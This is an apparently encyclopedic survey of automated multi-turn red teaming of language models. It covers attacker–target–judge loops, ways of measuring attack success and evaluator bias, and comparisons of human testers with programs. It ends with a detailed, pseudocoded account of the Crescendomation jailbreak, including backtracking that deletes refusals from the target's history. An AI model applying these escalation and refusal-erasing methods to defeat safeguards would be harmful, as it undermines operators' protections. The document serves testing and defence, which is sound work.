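# Automated Multi-Turn Red Teaming: Testing One Language Model with Another

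## What an automated attacker loop is

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. The practice spread from the military to information security and then to the evaluation of machine learning, according to *What is red-teaming?*, a page in the documentation for garak, a tool that probes language models for weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines red teaming as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. With AI models, this often means looking for inputs that produce behaviour the developer wanted to prevent.

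People can do multi-turn red teaming by hand, typing messages and reading replies. In an automated attacker loop, a second language model writes the messages. A program gets a message from that model, sends it to the system under test, passes the reply back and repeats, while a judge checks the replies for a failure. Skilled human testers are few and expensive, but a program can run thousands of these conversations.

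### Refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, which does not reliably teach it to refuse requests. Developers add this later through two kinds of training. In safety fine-tuning, they train the model further on data meant to make it safer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people evaluate the model's replies, and the training rewards the kind they prefer. Developers want the model to help with ordinary requests and decline those that could do serious harm, such as a request for instructions for building a weapon. The result is a learned tendency that fails on some inputs. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes attacks that exploit such failures as attempts to narrow the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do.

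Developers struggle to foresee which inputs will cause trouble. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users provoked it into sending racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) recount that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one.

In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary and wants output that the model should refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in something the model will read while it works for someone else, so the user is more often the victim. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives the example of text in an email, web page or code repository that tricks the model into uploading private data to an outside server.

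The term "prompt injection" has no settled definition. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa et al., 2025) uses it for any malicious instruction disguised as harmless input, and calls the planted kind "indirect". OpenAI likewise reports on both direct and indirect injections. When comparing results, it is better to check which text the attacker controlled than to rely on the label.

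### The parts of the loop, with a password

Suppose a tester instructs a chatbot, at the start of every conversation, that the password is "marigold" and that it must not reveal it to anyone. This chatbot is the *target*. A second language model, the *attacker*, receives a *goal*, which is one specific behaviour to draw out of the target. Here, that behaviour is revealing the password. The attacker's first message might ask for the password. The target declines and mentions a privacy rule. A program passes this reply to the attacker, which writes a second message about the rule.

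One message and one reply make a *turn*. After each turn, a *judge* decides whether the target has failed, and the exchange continues until the target reveals the password or the attacker has used all its allowed turns. The whole attempt is a *run*. Each run starts from an empty conversation, so the target has no record of earlier ones.

In this case the judge can be a line of code that looks for "marigold" in the reply. Perez and colleagues allowed for a similar judge, a short function that checks an output for a social security number, as an alternative to a trained classifier of offensive language. The code misses the failure if the target describes the flower so closely that anyone could guess the word. If the judge is instead a language model that hasn't been given the password, it may count an invented password as a success. Most goals also have no single word to search for.

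The chatbot in the example guards its secret because its operator instructed it to. To test a refusal that comes from training, the tester changes the goal and the judge but keeps the same loop.

Testers usually report an *attack success rate*. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) gives the typical meaning as the share of attempts that breach a model's safeguards, and adds that definitions may vary across studies. The variation can be large. Say the tester gives the chatbot twenty different passwords, one after another, and makes five runs at each. That is twenty goals and a hundred runs, with perhaps 600 messages in all. The password comes out in thirty runs, and those thirty cover twelve of the twenty passwords. The results then support three different rates:

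| What the tester counts | Sum | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Goals reached in at least one run (any-success rate) | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Single runs that succeed (average success rate) | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Replies that fail, out of all messages sent | 30 of 600 | 5% |

The last of these follows the wording of *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026), which divides failed responses by total inputs. All three describe the same chatbot on the same day. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack works better, rest on comparing things that aren't comparable or on measurements of low validity.

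### Why a fixed list cannot test a conversation

In a simpler test, the tester writes a fixed list of a few hundred forbidden requests, sends each one to the model and counts how many it fails to refuse. Every model gets the same requests, which makes the results easier to compare. Purpura and colleagues consider single messages ideal for testing applications that keep no conversation history.

Anyone who writes a list of test messages in advance has to write the second message before seeing the target chatbot's first reply. A follow-up about a privacy rule makes sense only if the target mentioned one. If the target instead changed the subject, asked a question back or denied having a password, the next message would need to be different in each case. Nobody could write a message for every possible reply beyond a few turns.

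Russinovich and colleagues name this dependence as the obstacle to building datasets of adaptive multi-turn attacks. In one experiment, they took the attacker's questions from conversations that had succeeded against other models and put them, unchanged, to GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro, both long since superseded. Some of the questions referred to replies that the new target had never given. The scripts still worked on most tasks, but attacks tailored to the target did better, and on some tasks the scripts' success rate fell almost to zero. A replayed script can therefore show that a weakness exists, but its failure is poor evidence of safety, because a live attacker would have adapted its questions to the replies.

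Some failures also take several turns to appear. Perez and colleagues used each of several methods to generate 4,000 dialogues, with up to eight messages a side, between an attacker and a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model. With every adversarial method, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the dialogue went on, which a list of opening questions could not have revealed. The more offensive replies there had been, the more likely the next one was to be offensive too. The chatbot's politeness came from a written prompt at the start of the conversation, and the rates are now out of date.

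Single-message and multi-turn tests are easy to combine. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) describes a framework that first tries each prompt as a single message and starts a conversation only if that fails.

### Refining one message, or holding a conversation

The phrase "multi-turn" covers two designs, which differ in whether the attacker loop sends the target the earlier conversation with each new message. A language model has no memory between replies and works only from the text the program supplies. A chatbot seems to remember because its software includes the earlier conversation every time.

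In single-message refinement, the program does not show the target any earlier attempts. The attacker writes a message, receives the target's reply and the judge's verdict, and writes an improved version, which the program sends to the target as the start of a new conversation. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, a method that works this way. Its attacker has the full record of earlier attempts, while the target answers each one "without context or history".

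In a conversation, the target also sees the earlier messages and replies. Write x₁, x₂, x₃ for the attacker's messages and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the target's replies. The target produces y₃ from x₃ alone under refinement, but from x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and x₃ in a conversation. The attacker can work from the same material either way (the goal, the earlier messages, the replies and the verdicts), so its log looks like a dialogue even when the target received each message separately.

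Successful refinement produces one message that anyone can store and send to another model, while a successful conversation produces a transcript whose last message may be quite ordinary without the turns before it. The compute used by the two methods can't be compared directly by counting queries and turns, because twenty refinement queries are twenty separate conversations, whereas twenty turns are one long conversation in which the target has more text to process at each turn.

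Papers do not always make this distinction clear. Purpura and colleagues separate the two designs, calling refinement the "iterative attack", but classify both as multi-turn attacks. The paper on financial services defines its attack run as a dialogue but then writes the target's reply as a function of the latest query alone, which, taken literally, is refinement. The word "iteration" also varies in meaning. Russinovich and colleagues use it for a complete fresh conversation, while Chao and colleagues use it for one try at a message. Readers can tell the designs apart by checking whether the program clears the target's history between messages.

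### From written questions to trained attackers

In 2022 Perez and colleagues had a language model write half a million questions for the Gopher chatbot, and a classifier marked 3.7% of the replies as offensive, giving 18,444 failing test cases. They also ran the automated dialogues described above and trained one version of their question-writer by rewarding it for drawing out offensive replies, so both automated conversation and trained attackers date back to at least 2022. In those dialogues, the attacker saw the chatbot's replies but received no verdict on them. In 2023 PAIR fed verdicts back to the attacker, but only for single-message attacks. Crescendomation, which Russinovich and colleagues published in 2024, fed them back during a conversation that the target could see. Both programs used existing general-purpose models as attackers. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT‑Red, an attacker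 that it trained against a changing population of defending models, using as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. Post-training is the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from text.

### Who tests, and what repeats

The results of human red teaming depend on who does the testing. Automation does not remove this *evaluator bias*, the part of a result that comes from the tester rather than the target. A program can apply the same procedure to every target, but it is still one particular tester, with one attacker model and one set of instructions.

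Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested how instructions affect attack success. They varied only the instructions and kept the attacker model, the attack method and the judge fixed. They combined five templates from real exercises with three kinds of harm and three levels of detail to make 45 sets of instructions, then ran 100 attacks from each set on each of five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Instructions that named the risk very broadly or very exactly led to more successes than those in between. Instructions with examples were associated with higher success rates, and instructions with explicit definitions of harm were associated with lower ones.

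The finding about detail is firmer than the one about examples and definitions, because the experimenters set the level of detail themselves. The examples and definitions came with the five templates, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the text. Feffer and colleagues also used PAIR, so their experiment tested refined single messages. They did not test whether instructions matter as much over a long conversation, though there is no obvious reason why instructions would matter less there.

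The other difficulty is that repeated runs produce different conversations. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. With a list of prompts, this affects each reply separately, but in a conversation the changes build on each other. A different phrase in the first reply leads to a different second message, and a few turns later two runs may have little in common except the goal. Russinovich and colleagues ran their program ten times on each task for this reason. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attack success rate is specific to the session that produced it and may not be reproducible, and they suggest running the test several times to get even a rough figure.

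It is easy to mistake a lucky conversation for a better attacker, or the reverse. If one team gets the password out of the chatbot in a single run and another team does not, both teams would have to repeat the test many times to find out which explains the difference.

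## Deciding between human testers and a program

Suppose a company wants to know which of two chatbots is safer to release. It gives one to an experienced tester and the other to a new hire, and each makes 100 attempts to draw out forbidden behaviour. The experienced tester succeeds 60 times and the new hire 20 times. Even if the chatbots are equally robust, the testers' difference in skill could produce this gap.

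### Evaluator bias as part of a sum

A simple statistical model treats the success rate that one tester gets against one target as a sum of five parts:

success rate = average + target's weakness + tester's skill + interaction + chance

The average covers every tester and target in the comparison. The target's weakness is how far its rate across all testers is above or below that average. The tester's skill is the same difference for one person or program across all targets. An interaction occurs when a tester does better or worse against one target than skill and weakness predict. For instance, a Portuguese speaker may be an average tester overall but a very good one against a model whose developers trained it to refuse mainly in English. Chance is the variation that remains when the same tester attacks the same target again.

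Evaluator bias is the skill term plus the interaction term, since both would change if someone else did the testing. In the company's case, the average is 40%, the expert's skill is +20 points and the novice's is −20. Both chatbots have a weakness of zero relative to the average, so the whole 40-point gap is evaluator bias.

More attempts would not help. With 100 independent attempts each, the gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so it would already appear to be a statistically significant difference between the chatbots. With 10,000 attempts each, the estimate would be more precise, but it would still measure the difference between the two employees. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction between reliability, which concerns sampling variation, and validity, which concerns systematic mismeasurement, and they worry mainly about validity.

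The sum is an approximation because success rates can't go above 100% or below zero. An expert and a novice will look alike against a target that almost anyone can break. A target's weakness also depends on which testers the average includes. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), which describes an online game where players try to get a password out of a chatbot, treats each player's session as a random draw from a population of attackers. A chatbot that is robust against the people who play such games can still be weak against professionals. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the attacker's resources, information and constraints before they compare success rates.

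### Crossed designs and fixed programs

In a crossed design, every tester attacks every target. If the company had done this, it would have filled in four cells instead of two:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 60% | 60% |
| Novice | 20% | 20% |
| Average | 40% | 40% |

The gap between the chatbots is now zero, and the gap between the testers appears as a separate result. The drawback is that every tester has to test every chatbot. Testers also learn as they go, so they are better prepared for the second chatbot they attack, and the organisers need to vary the order.

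Using one fixed program to test both chatbots is cheaper. If the program succeeds in 35% of attempts against each, the gap is again zero, because the program's skill is the same in both tests and cancels when the company subtracts one rate from the other. The 35% itself still depends on that skill, and a stronger program might have succeeded in 70% of attempts against both.

The interaction between the program and the chatbot does not cancel out either. Suppose the program's usual approach works especially well on chatbot A, so the program scores 35% there and 15% against chatbot B, although a broad group of testers would find the two equally weak. The company could run the program a thousand times and get the same misleading 20-point gap. To reveal the problem, the company would need several testers or programs with different approaches, and each would have to attack each chatbot several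 times to distinguish an interaction from luck.

Large human tests sometimes come close to a crossed design. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for training models to prioritize instructions correctly, 127 remote workers in the United States attacked GPT-5-Mini and a hardened version of it. Each worker received ten combinations of a system and a type of task, and most combinations went to 17 workers, so no single person's skill could decide a result. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the ordinary model and 11.7% against the hardened one, or 7.1% when a monitor also checked the hardened model's output. They averaged 33 attempts per task against the ordinary model and 52 against the hardened one. Their success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%, a slightly larger proportional drop than in the per-task figures.

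### How much human testers differ

Random assignment is another way to keep testers' skill from distorting a comparison. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic models of three sizes and four types. The workers held open-ended conversations, usually of one to four turns, without knowing which model they were attacking. The models are now obsolete, but the data on the testers are still useful.

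About 50 of the roughly 300 workers made around 80% of the attempts. Their habits therefore dominate the dataset, but the number of attempts doesn't measure how good they were at the job. To measure ability, the researchers fitted a statistical model to scores of how harmful the target's worst reply was, with a separate term for each worker. They found that some workers were particularly effective and others particularly ineffective.

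To check whether these differences had distorted their comparison of models, the researchers controlled for the individual worker, how harmful the worker's intent was and the recruitment platform. Their main findings held. For example, models trained with human feedback still became harder to break as they grew. Testers can therefore differ a great deal without distorting a comparison, if they are spread fairly across the targets. The 40-point gap in the company's test arose because people of different skill were each given a different chatbot.

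Payment also affected the results. Workers on the larger platform earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some repeatedly filled in the same template to finish faster. The group also missed some types of attack. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code, although the training data included code, and Anthropic's staff informally found a successful type of attack that does not appear in the dataset.

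The spread is just as wide among people who choose to take part. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 400 days of activity on Crucible, a free website with hacking challenges run by Dreadnode, which also develops tools for automated red teaming. The data cover 1,674 users and 30 challenges built on language models. The median user made 18 attempts, and the most active made 37,698, more than a sixth of the total. About 41% of users solved no challenges.

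### What testers know about the harm

Testers differ in experience as well as skill, and some failures are hard to recognise or think of without relevant experience. *STAR* (2024), a method for red teaming with attention to social groups, starts from the expectation that people are often more familiar with the stereotypes and hate speech aimed at their own group. Its organisers recruited testers and annotators evenly across several demographic groups and asked testers to write attacks concerning their own group. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) similarly argues that a homogeneous team may overlook the most stigmatised communities and miss subtle forms of stereotyping.

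In terms of the sum, this is a claim about interaction. A tester may be no better than others overall but much better at finding one kind of failure. The claim is plausible, but it needs different evidence from the claim that some testers are more skilled. Ganguli and colleagues could not test it because they collected their data anonymously and could not link workers' demographic answers to their attacks.

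The same problem arises earlier, when people choose which harms to test for. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) points out that most red-teaming datasets consist of English prompts, and that harms to migrants, young people or LGBTQ+ people may go unexamined if no prompt reflects their experience. A program that works through such a dataset gives every model the same incomplete test, so its results will look consistent despite the omission.

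### Three comparisons of people with programs

#### Professional testers against six older programs

The best-known result in favour of human testers comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and testing to AI developers. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced testers in 2024. Most of them had tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. The testers worked through 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. They could talk to the model for as many turns as they liked but could not see its internal workings.

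For each request, one tester had up to 30 minutes. If that person succeeded only partly, a second tester started from scratch. A reviewer checked apparent successes and could send a rejected one to a third tester, and a language model made the final check. The researchers also ran six automated attacks using the same requests. The targets were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, hardened by different methods. RR alters the model's internal activity, LAT trains it while disturbing that activity, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through an answer.

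| Defence | Human testers | Six programs combined | Best single program |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |

The column for the combined programs counts a request as broken if any of the six succeeded, which favours automation. Human testers still did better by 20 to 65 percentage points. Against a fourth defence, a closed product called CYGNET, they reached a 70.4% success rate. Its developers had reported 0% for earlier attacks, but with a different set-up. The researchers later released a dataset of 537 successful conversations. It leaves out failed attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

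The table is also good evidence that a defence's relative strength depends on whether people or programs attack it. RR and LAT are about equally strong against the programs but 24 points apart against people. LAT and DERTA are 58 points apart against the programs but only about 12 against people. A developer choosing a defence on the automated results would rank these three correctly but badly misjudge the gaps between them. CYGNET's rank differs between the two sets of results, since people broke it more often than RR, although the automated figure for CYGNET comes from its own developers.

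Li and colleagues warn against reading their results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human testing is superior. All six programs tried to succeed with a single message, while about 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn. The experiment therefore tests the effect of holding a conversation as much as the effect of using human testers. The researchers left out Crescendomation, a program that holds conversations, because its code was not yet available.

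#### Users who wrote scripts against users who typed

Mulla and colleagues report the opposite result. Users eventually solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they automated at least some of their work, and 47.6% of those they worked on only by hand. The automated group was small, with 347 pairings of a user and a challenge, or about one in twenty. In 187 of those, the user combined scripts with manual work.

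"Automated" here means any script, including one that runs through a long list of variations, not just an attacker loop. Users also chose their own method. Someone able and willing to write a script is probably more skilled and determined than the typical visitor, and might have solved more challenges by hand as well. The researchers discuss another selection effect, which is that people tend to automate when a challenge is too hard to solve quickly.

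Another problem is how the researchers identified automation. Their initial rules labelled any session of more than 1,000 requests as automated and any session of ten or fewer as manual. They then used a trained classifier and two language models to sort less obvious cases. Anyone who gave up after five tries therefore counted as a manual user who had failed. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. Users who automated had a 22-point advantage but made about sixty times as many attempts per session, and the data cannot show how much of that advantage would remain if both groups had tried equally often.

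#### A crowd against one search program

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compared human testers and a program more directly in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In their online contest, more than 500 participants competed for prize money by attacking AI agents with prompt injection. They also built a program in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the planted text and kept the versions that scored best. Both covered the same 29 scenarios, each pairing a model with a defence.

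In each of the 29 scenarios, at least one human tester succeeded, so the testers as a group had a 100% success rate. The program succeeded in 20 (69%), with up to 800 queries per scenario. But only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them scored 75%, slightly ahead of the program, and the other two scored below it.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. Up to several hundred people attacked each scenario, while the program had a single run without restarts, and the researchers expect that several independent runs would have helped it considerably. The participants also put much more effort into some scenarios than others. The experiment is evidence that a large crowd beats one run of a program, and that the same program is roughly level with a strong individual.

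### Why the results point in different directions

"Human performance" means something different in each of these studies because the participants differed so much. Li and colleagues used paid professionals, while anyone could sign up for Crucible, and many who did solved nothing. An average over all participants mostly reflects the beginners, and Nasr and colleagues caution that such an average can make human attackers look weaker than they are.

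Whether a study counts individuals or groups matters just as much. If ten people each have an independent 20% chance of breaking a target, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. The contest's 100% is a group figure like this, while Crucible's 47.6% is for users working alone. Li and colleagues' figure falls in between, with up to three people for each request.

None of the three studies gave people and programs equal amounts of money or time. An equal budget is also hard to define, because a person writes a few careful messages in the time a program takes to send hundreds. Allowing both the same number of messages favours people, while allowing both the same number of hours favours programs. Li and colleagues note that human testing cost orders of magnitude more than their automated attacks, and that the results might differ if the costs were equal.

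The kind of task also affects the result. Crucible's challenges typically hide a secret string, and the website confirms at once whether a user has found it, which suits a script that tries hundreds of variations. One automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. Nasr and colleagues write that simple algorithms proved far better than people at fooling image classifiers, whereas attacks on ordinary computer systems still depend mainly on human ingenuity, except when the attack is a simple search, as in cracking passwords. Attacks on language models have elements of both kinds.

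Finally, the programs date from different periods. Li and colleagues tested methods such as PAIR, from 2023, on targets that are now outdated. The search program in the 2025 contest used a newer language model to suggest changes and came much closer to matching the human contestants. All three comparisons predate GPT‑Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, so they don't reliably show how the best current programs compare with people.

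### What people do better

A developer often needs to know whether anyone can break a product. For that purpose, the important scenarios are the nine that the crowd solved and the program missed. A developer who used only the program would have had no sign that those nine were vulnerable.

People also supply new ideas. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategies among those their program had found. The automated search was good at adapting known approaches to a particular defence, but somebody had to come up with those approaches first. *Gandalf the Red* likewise reports that automated methods based on language models struggle to produce diverse attacks.

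Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who helps to build an automated testing agent at Dreadnode, told Help Net Security in *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that skilled people still outperform it in several areas, including reasoning over many steps, social engineering that depends heavily on context, and attacks on new kinds of system with little history to draw on. Nobody had formally compared the agent with expert testers, so this is an informed opinion, but it carries some weight because Dheekonda had a commercial reason to say the opposite.

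*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement instead of replacing it. It compares red teaming with content moderation, where companies have also pushed to automate difficult human work. Red teaming has no standard definition of success, so someone has to decide what counts as a failure. A company that automates all its red teaming may, after a few years, no longer employ anyone who can make that decision well.

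### What programs do better

Repeating a test is much cheaper with a program than with human testers. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, seven experts spent a total of 144 hours on attacks, which cost about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked against at least one model. Each submission therefore cost roughly $7, and each success $52. The total is reasonable for a single study, but a developer that wanted to repeat the test for every new version of a model would have to pay it each time.

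The developer would also have to find the same seven people. By the next version they will have learned from the first test, and some may have left. The developer could not tell whether a lower success rate came from a better model or a weaker team. A program with a fixed attacker model and fixed instructions keeps the attacker's skill constant. This makes it better suited to tracking a model over time or comparing two candidates for release, even if its skill is mediocre.

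Programs can also test a wider range of attacks. A team of seven can't try every combination of harm, language and approach, and people tend to return to whatever worked last time. Srivastava and colleagues think the main benefit of automation is continuous testing at a scale that manual work can't reach.

Welfare is another reason to use programs, since human testers spend their days trying to produce disturbing text and then reading it. Ganguli and colleagues gave their workers explicit warnings, let them choose their own topics and asked reviewers how the work made them feel. The 49 replies, from 15 people, showed little distress, and several reviewers said they enjoyed the work. This is reassuring, but the group was small, had chosen the work and could skip upsetting conversations. The concern is greater when organisers ask people to draw out stereotypes about their own groups. A program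 would spare them this, but it lacks the experience that organisers invited them for.

### How teams divide the work in 2026

Most teams now use both human testers and programs, giving people the work that needs judgement and programs the work that has to be done in volume.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a system in which a human operator chooses the goals, stating in ordinary language what to test and how aggressively. An AI agent then selects from more than 45 types of attack and 450 ways of transforming a prompt, runs the attacks and writes up the results. In a demonstration, one operator pursued 68 goals against Llama Scout, a mid-sized open model from 2025, and the agent carried out 674 attacks in about three hours. About 85% of the attacks succeeded. Help Net Security notes that this result is weak evidence about stronger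 current models and that a full assessment takes days. The demonstration shows how fast the work can go, but it included no human team, so it does not show that the agent finds what experts would find.

People also invent many of the approaches that programs then repeat. Russinovich and colleagues, for instance, first carried out the Crescendo attack by hand, with at most four attempts at each task. This showed that the attack could work, and automating it afterwards let them measure how often it succeeded.

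People check the program's verdicts after it has finished. In *Autonomous Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Medeiros, Vieira and colleagues had specialised agents question several models in Brazilian Portuguese about three sensitive subjects. This produced 4,484 exchanges with the models that had safety training. Three psychologists then rated a sample of 353 replies without knowing the program's verdicts. The program agreed fairly well with the majority view, but the psychologists often disagreed with one another. A human check therefore brings back some evaluator bias at the judging stage, and it takes more than one checker to reveal it.

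The last human task is to sort the findings. A program can produce hundreds of apparent failures in an afternoon, and Help Net Security gives the example of a dashboard with 232 "critical" ones. Some will be real dangers, some will be harmless in the product's setting, and some will be mistakes by the judge. Someone who knows the product and its users has to decide which to fix first and which to accept as known risks, and this work grows with every attack the program runs.

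The balance between people and programs depends on what the team needs to find out. To compare two models, the team should run the same program on both, preferably alongside a second program that tends to attack differently, and have people check a sample of the verdicts. To find out whether a determined attacker could get through, it should spend more of its money on skilled people and tell them about the defences in place, as Nasr and colleagues recommend. A program is still useful as a first pass, because it finds the easy failures cheaply and leaves the experts more time for the hard ones.

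## Running one conversation, step by step

After every reply, an attacker loop must select the text to send each model next. Crescendomation is a useful example because its rules are short and several testing tools have adopted them. Russinovich and colleagues built it in 2024 to automate their Crescendo attack and presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

The program keeps separate histories for the attacker and the target because neither model retains anything between calls. The target's history contains the conversation so far, and the attacker's contains its own past messages, short summaries of the target's replies, and scores.

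### The algorithm

One run looks like this in plain pseudocode:

```
target_history   = empty
attacker_history = empty
last_reply       = nothing
backtracks       = 0

repeat for up to 10 turns:

    give the attacker the goal, attacker_history and last_reply
    the attacker writes a summary of last_reply and a new message
    add the summary and the message to attacker_history

    send target_history and the message to the target
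    last_reply = the target's answer

    if last_reply is a refusal and backtracks < 10:
        mark the message as refused in attacker_history
        add 1 to backtracks
        start the next turn        (target_history has not changed)

    add the message and last_reply to target_history
    the judge scores last_reply against the goal
    add the score to attacker_history
    if the goal is reached, stop
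```

This differs from the published algorithm in three small ways. The published algorithm has no line for stopping at a success and doesn't mark refused messages, although the paper's text describes both. The algorithm also saves each summary at the end of the turn instead of immediately.

The attacker receives only the latest reply in full. It receives the summaries of older replies, which keep its input short. The target receives every earlier message and reply word for word, except those the program has deleted.

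The refusal check and the scoring are separate steps because a reply can be neither a refusal nor a success. A model that Russinovich and colleagues call the Refusal Judge checks whether the target declined or a content filter intervened. If neither happened, the main judge decides whether the reply achieves the goal, estimates how far it does so as a percentage, and explains its decision. A second judge then checks that verdict for errors. The program passes the verdict and the percentage back to the attacker, which can use them to tell whether the conversation is moving toward the goal.

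*Backtracking* means deleting a refused message from the target's history and trying another in its place. The program can backtrack at most ten times, which keeps it from rephrasing forever. After that, it leaves any further refusals in the target's history and scores them like other replies.

The paper is unclear about how the cap on backtracks and the turn limit work together. In the published algorithm, a refused message uses up a turn, so a run of ten turns could never exceed a cap of ten. Yet the paper also reports tests with ten turns and a cap of twenty, which would be pointless under that rule. The program may have counted refused messages separately. If so, a run with both limits set to ten could send the target twenty messages instead of ten.

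Tools that offer a "Crescendo" test also set different limits on the attacker, so two teams can both report a Crescendo result after giving it very different opportunities to succeed. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for testing AI systems, includes the authors' own version, with defaults of ten turns and ten backtracks. The toolkit from Strands Agents has the same defaults, but according to its documentation, it gives up after recovering from that many refusals, whereas the published algorithm continues past the limit. A sample configuration in Promptfoo's *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Strategy* allows five turns and five backtracks.

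### Four turns of the password example

Suppose Crescendomation tests the chatbot guarding the password "marigold", and the judge is a language model that knows the password. The chatbot answers message 1 without revealing anything about the password, and it refuses message 2. In reply 3, it reveals that the password is a flower, which the judge scores at 30%. It reveals the password itself in reply 4.

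| After turn | Target's history | Attacker's history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message 1, reply 1 | Message 1 (0%) |
| 2 | Message 1, reply 1 | Message 1 (0%), summary of reply 1, message 2 (refused) |
| 3 | Message 1, reply 1, message 3, reply 3 | Message 1 (0%), summary of reply 1, message 2 (refused), summary of the refusal, message 3 (30%) |
| 4 | Message 1, reply 1, message 3, reply 3, message 4, reply 4 | Message 1 (0%), summary of reply 1, message 2 (refused), summary of the refusal, message 3 (30%), summary of reply 3, message 4 (100%, success) |

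The target's history is the same after turn 2 as after turn 1, so when message 3 arrives, the target has no record of the refusal. The attacker still has the refused message in its history and the full text of the refusal as the latest reply.

By the end, the target has answered four messages, but its history contains only three of them. If the tester publishes that history as the transcript, readers will think the target never refused. The tester should save both histories and report how many refusals the program deleted. Russinovich and colleagues report refusal counts for each model and task.

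### Why only the attacker keeps the refusals

Language models tend to continue the patterns in the text they receive. Russinovich and colleagues write that models give particular weight to recent text, especially text they produced themselves. A refusal is recent text that the target produced, so leaving it in the history probably makes another refusal more likely. Deleting the refusal and the message that prompted it returns the conversation to the point just before the failed attempt.

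The attacker needs the record because without it, it would have the same input as before message 2 and might well write nearly the same message again. PyRIT stores the refused text for use in backtracking, and an earlier version passes that text to the attacker along with the request for the next message.

Many real users can do the same. People who use a model through its programming interface usually send the whole conversation with each request, and can leave out any part of it. Some chat websites let users edit a message and send it again. Russinovich and colleagues used this feature in ChatGPT and Gemini in their manual tests, and started a new conversation on websites that lacked it. Starting over works less well because the user loses the useful replies along with the refusal, and sending the same messages again may not produce the same replies.

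Users can't delete a refusal from a customer-service chatbot that keeps its own history and has no edit button. Testing such a chatbot with backtracking would make it look weaker than it is in actual use. Testing tools can account for this. Promptfoo, for example, sends the entire history with each turn by default but has a setting to change that.

Providers could also make backtracking harder. In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest that providers keep their own record of refused or abandoned exchanges and make a short version available to the model or to a monitoring system. A user could still edit a message but could no longer hide that the model had refused the original.

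### What the 2024 tests found

Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4 as the attacker and for all the judges. They allowed ten turns per run and usually made ten runs at each goal. Their automated tests covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-Pro, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-2 70B. Newer models have replaced all five, so the success rates are out of date. Against GPT-4, 56.2% of runs succeeded, and the attacker achieved 49 of the 50 goals at least once.

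#### The backtracking test

To measure how much backtracking helped, the researchers ran the program against GPT-4 on 15 goals with a limit of 0, 5 or 10 backtracks. When the limit was 0, refusals stayed in the target's history, but the attacker still had its own record. The test therefore isolates the effect of deleting refusals from the target's history.

The effect of backtracking depended on the goal. The attack achieved one goal, a piece of political misinformation, in every run even without backtracking. Other goals, including one involving hate speech, were difficult to achieve without it. This makes sense because backtracking can only help when the target refuses.

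Backtracking might also have helped by giving the program more tries, if refused messages did not count as turns. The researchers largely addressed this possibility by running some tests with twenty turns instead of ten. The extra turns partly made up for the missing backtracks but did not work as well as backtracking. The test covers only one old target and 15 goals, so it is better evidence that deletion can help than of how much it helps.

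#### Nine goals by hand

In another test, the program attacked GPT-4 on 100 goals drawn at random from HarmBench and reached 91 of them at least once. Russinovich and colleagues then tried the other nine by hand with the same kind of attack and reached them all.

All nine failures therefore came from the program, not the strength of the target. A developer who concluded from ten failed runs on one of these goals that the model was safe there would have been wrong. The result is weaker as a comparison of people with programs, because the people had invented the attack and worked only on goals where the program had already failed. The comparison therefore could not reveal goals where the program was better.

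### Searching for a single message

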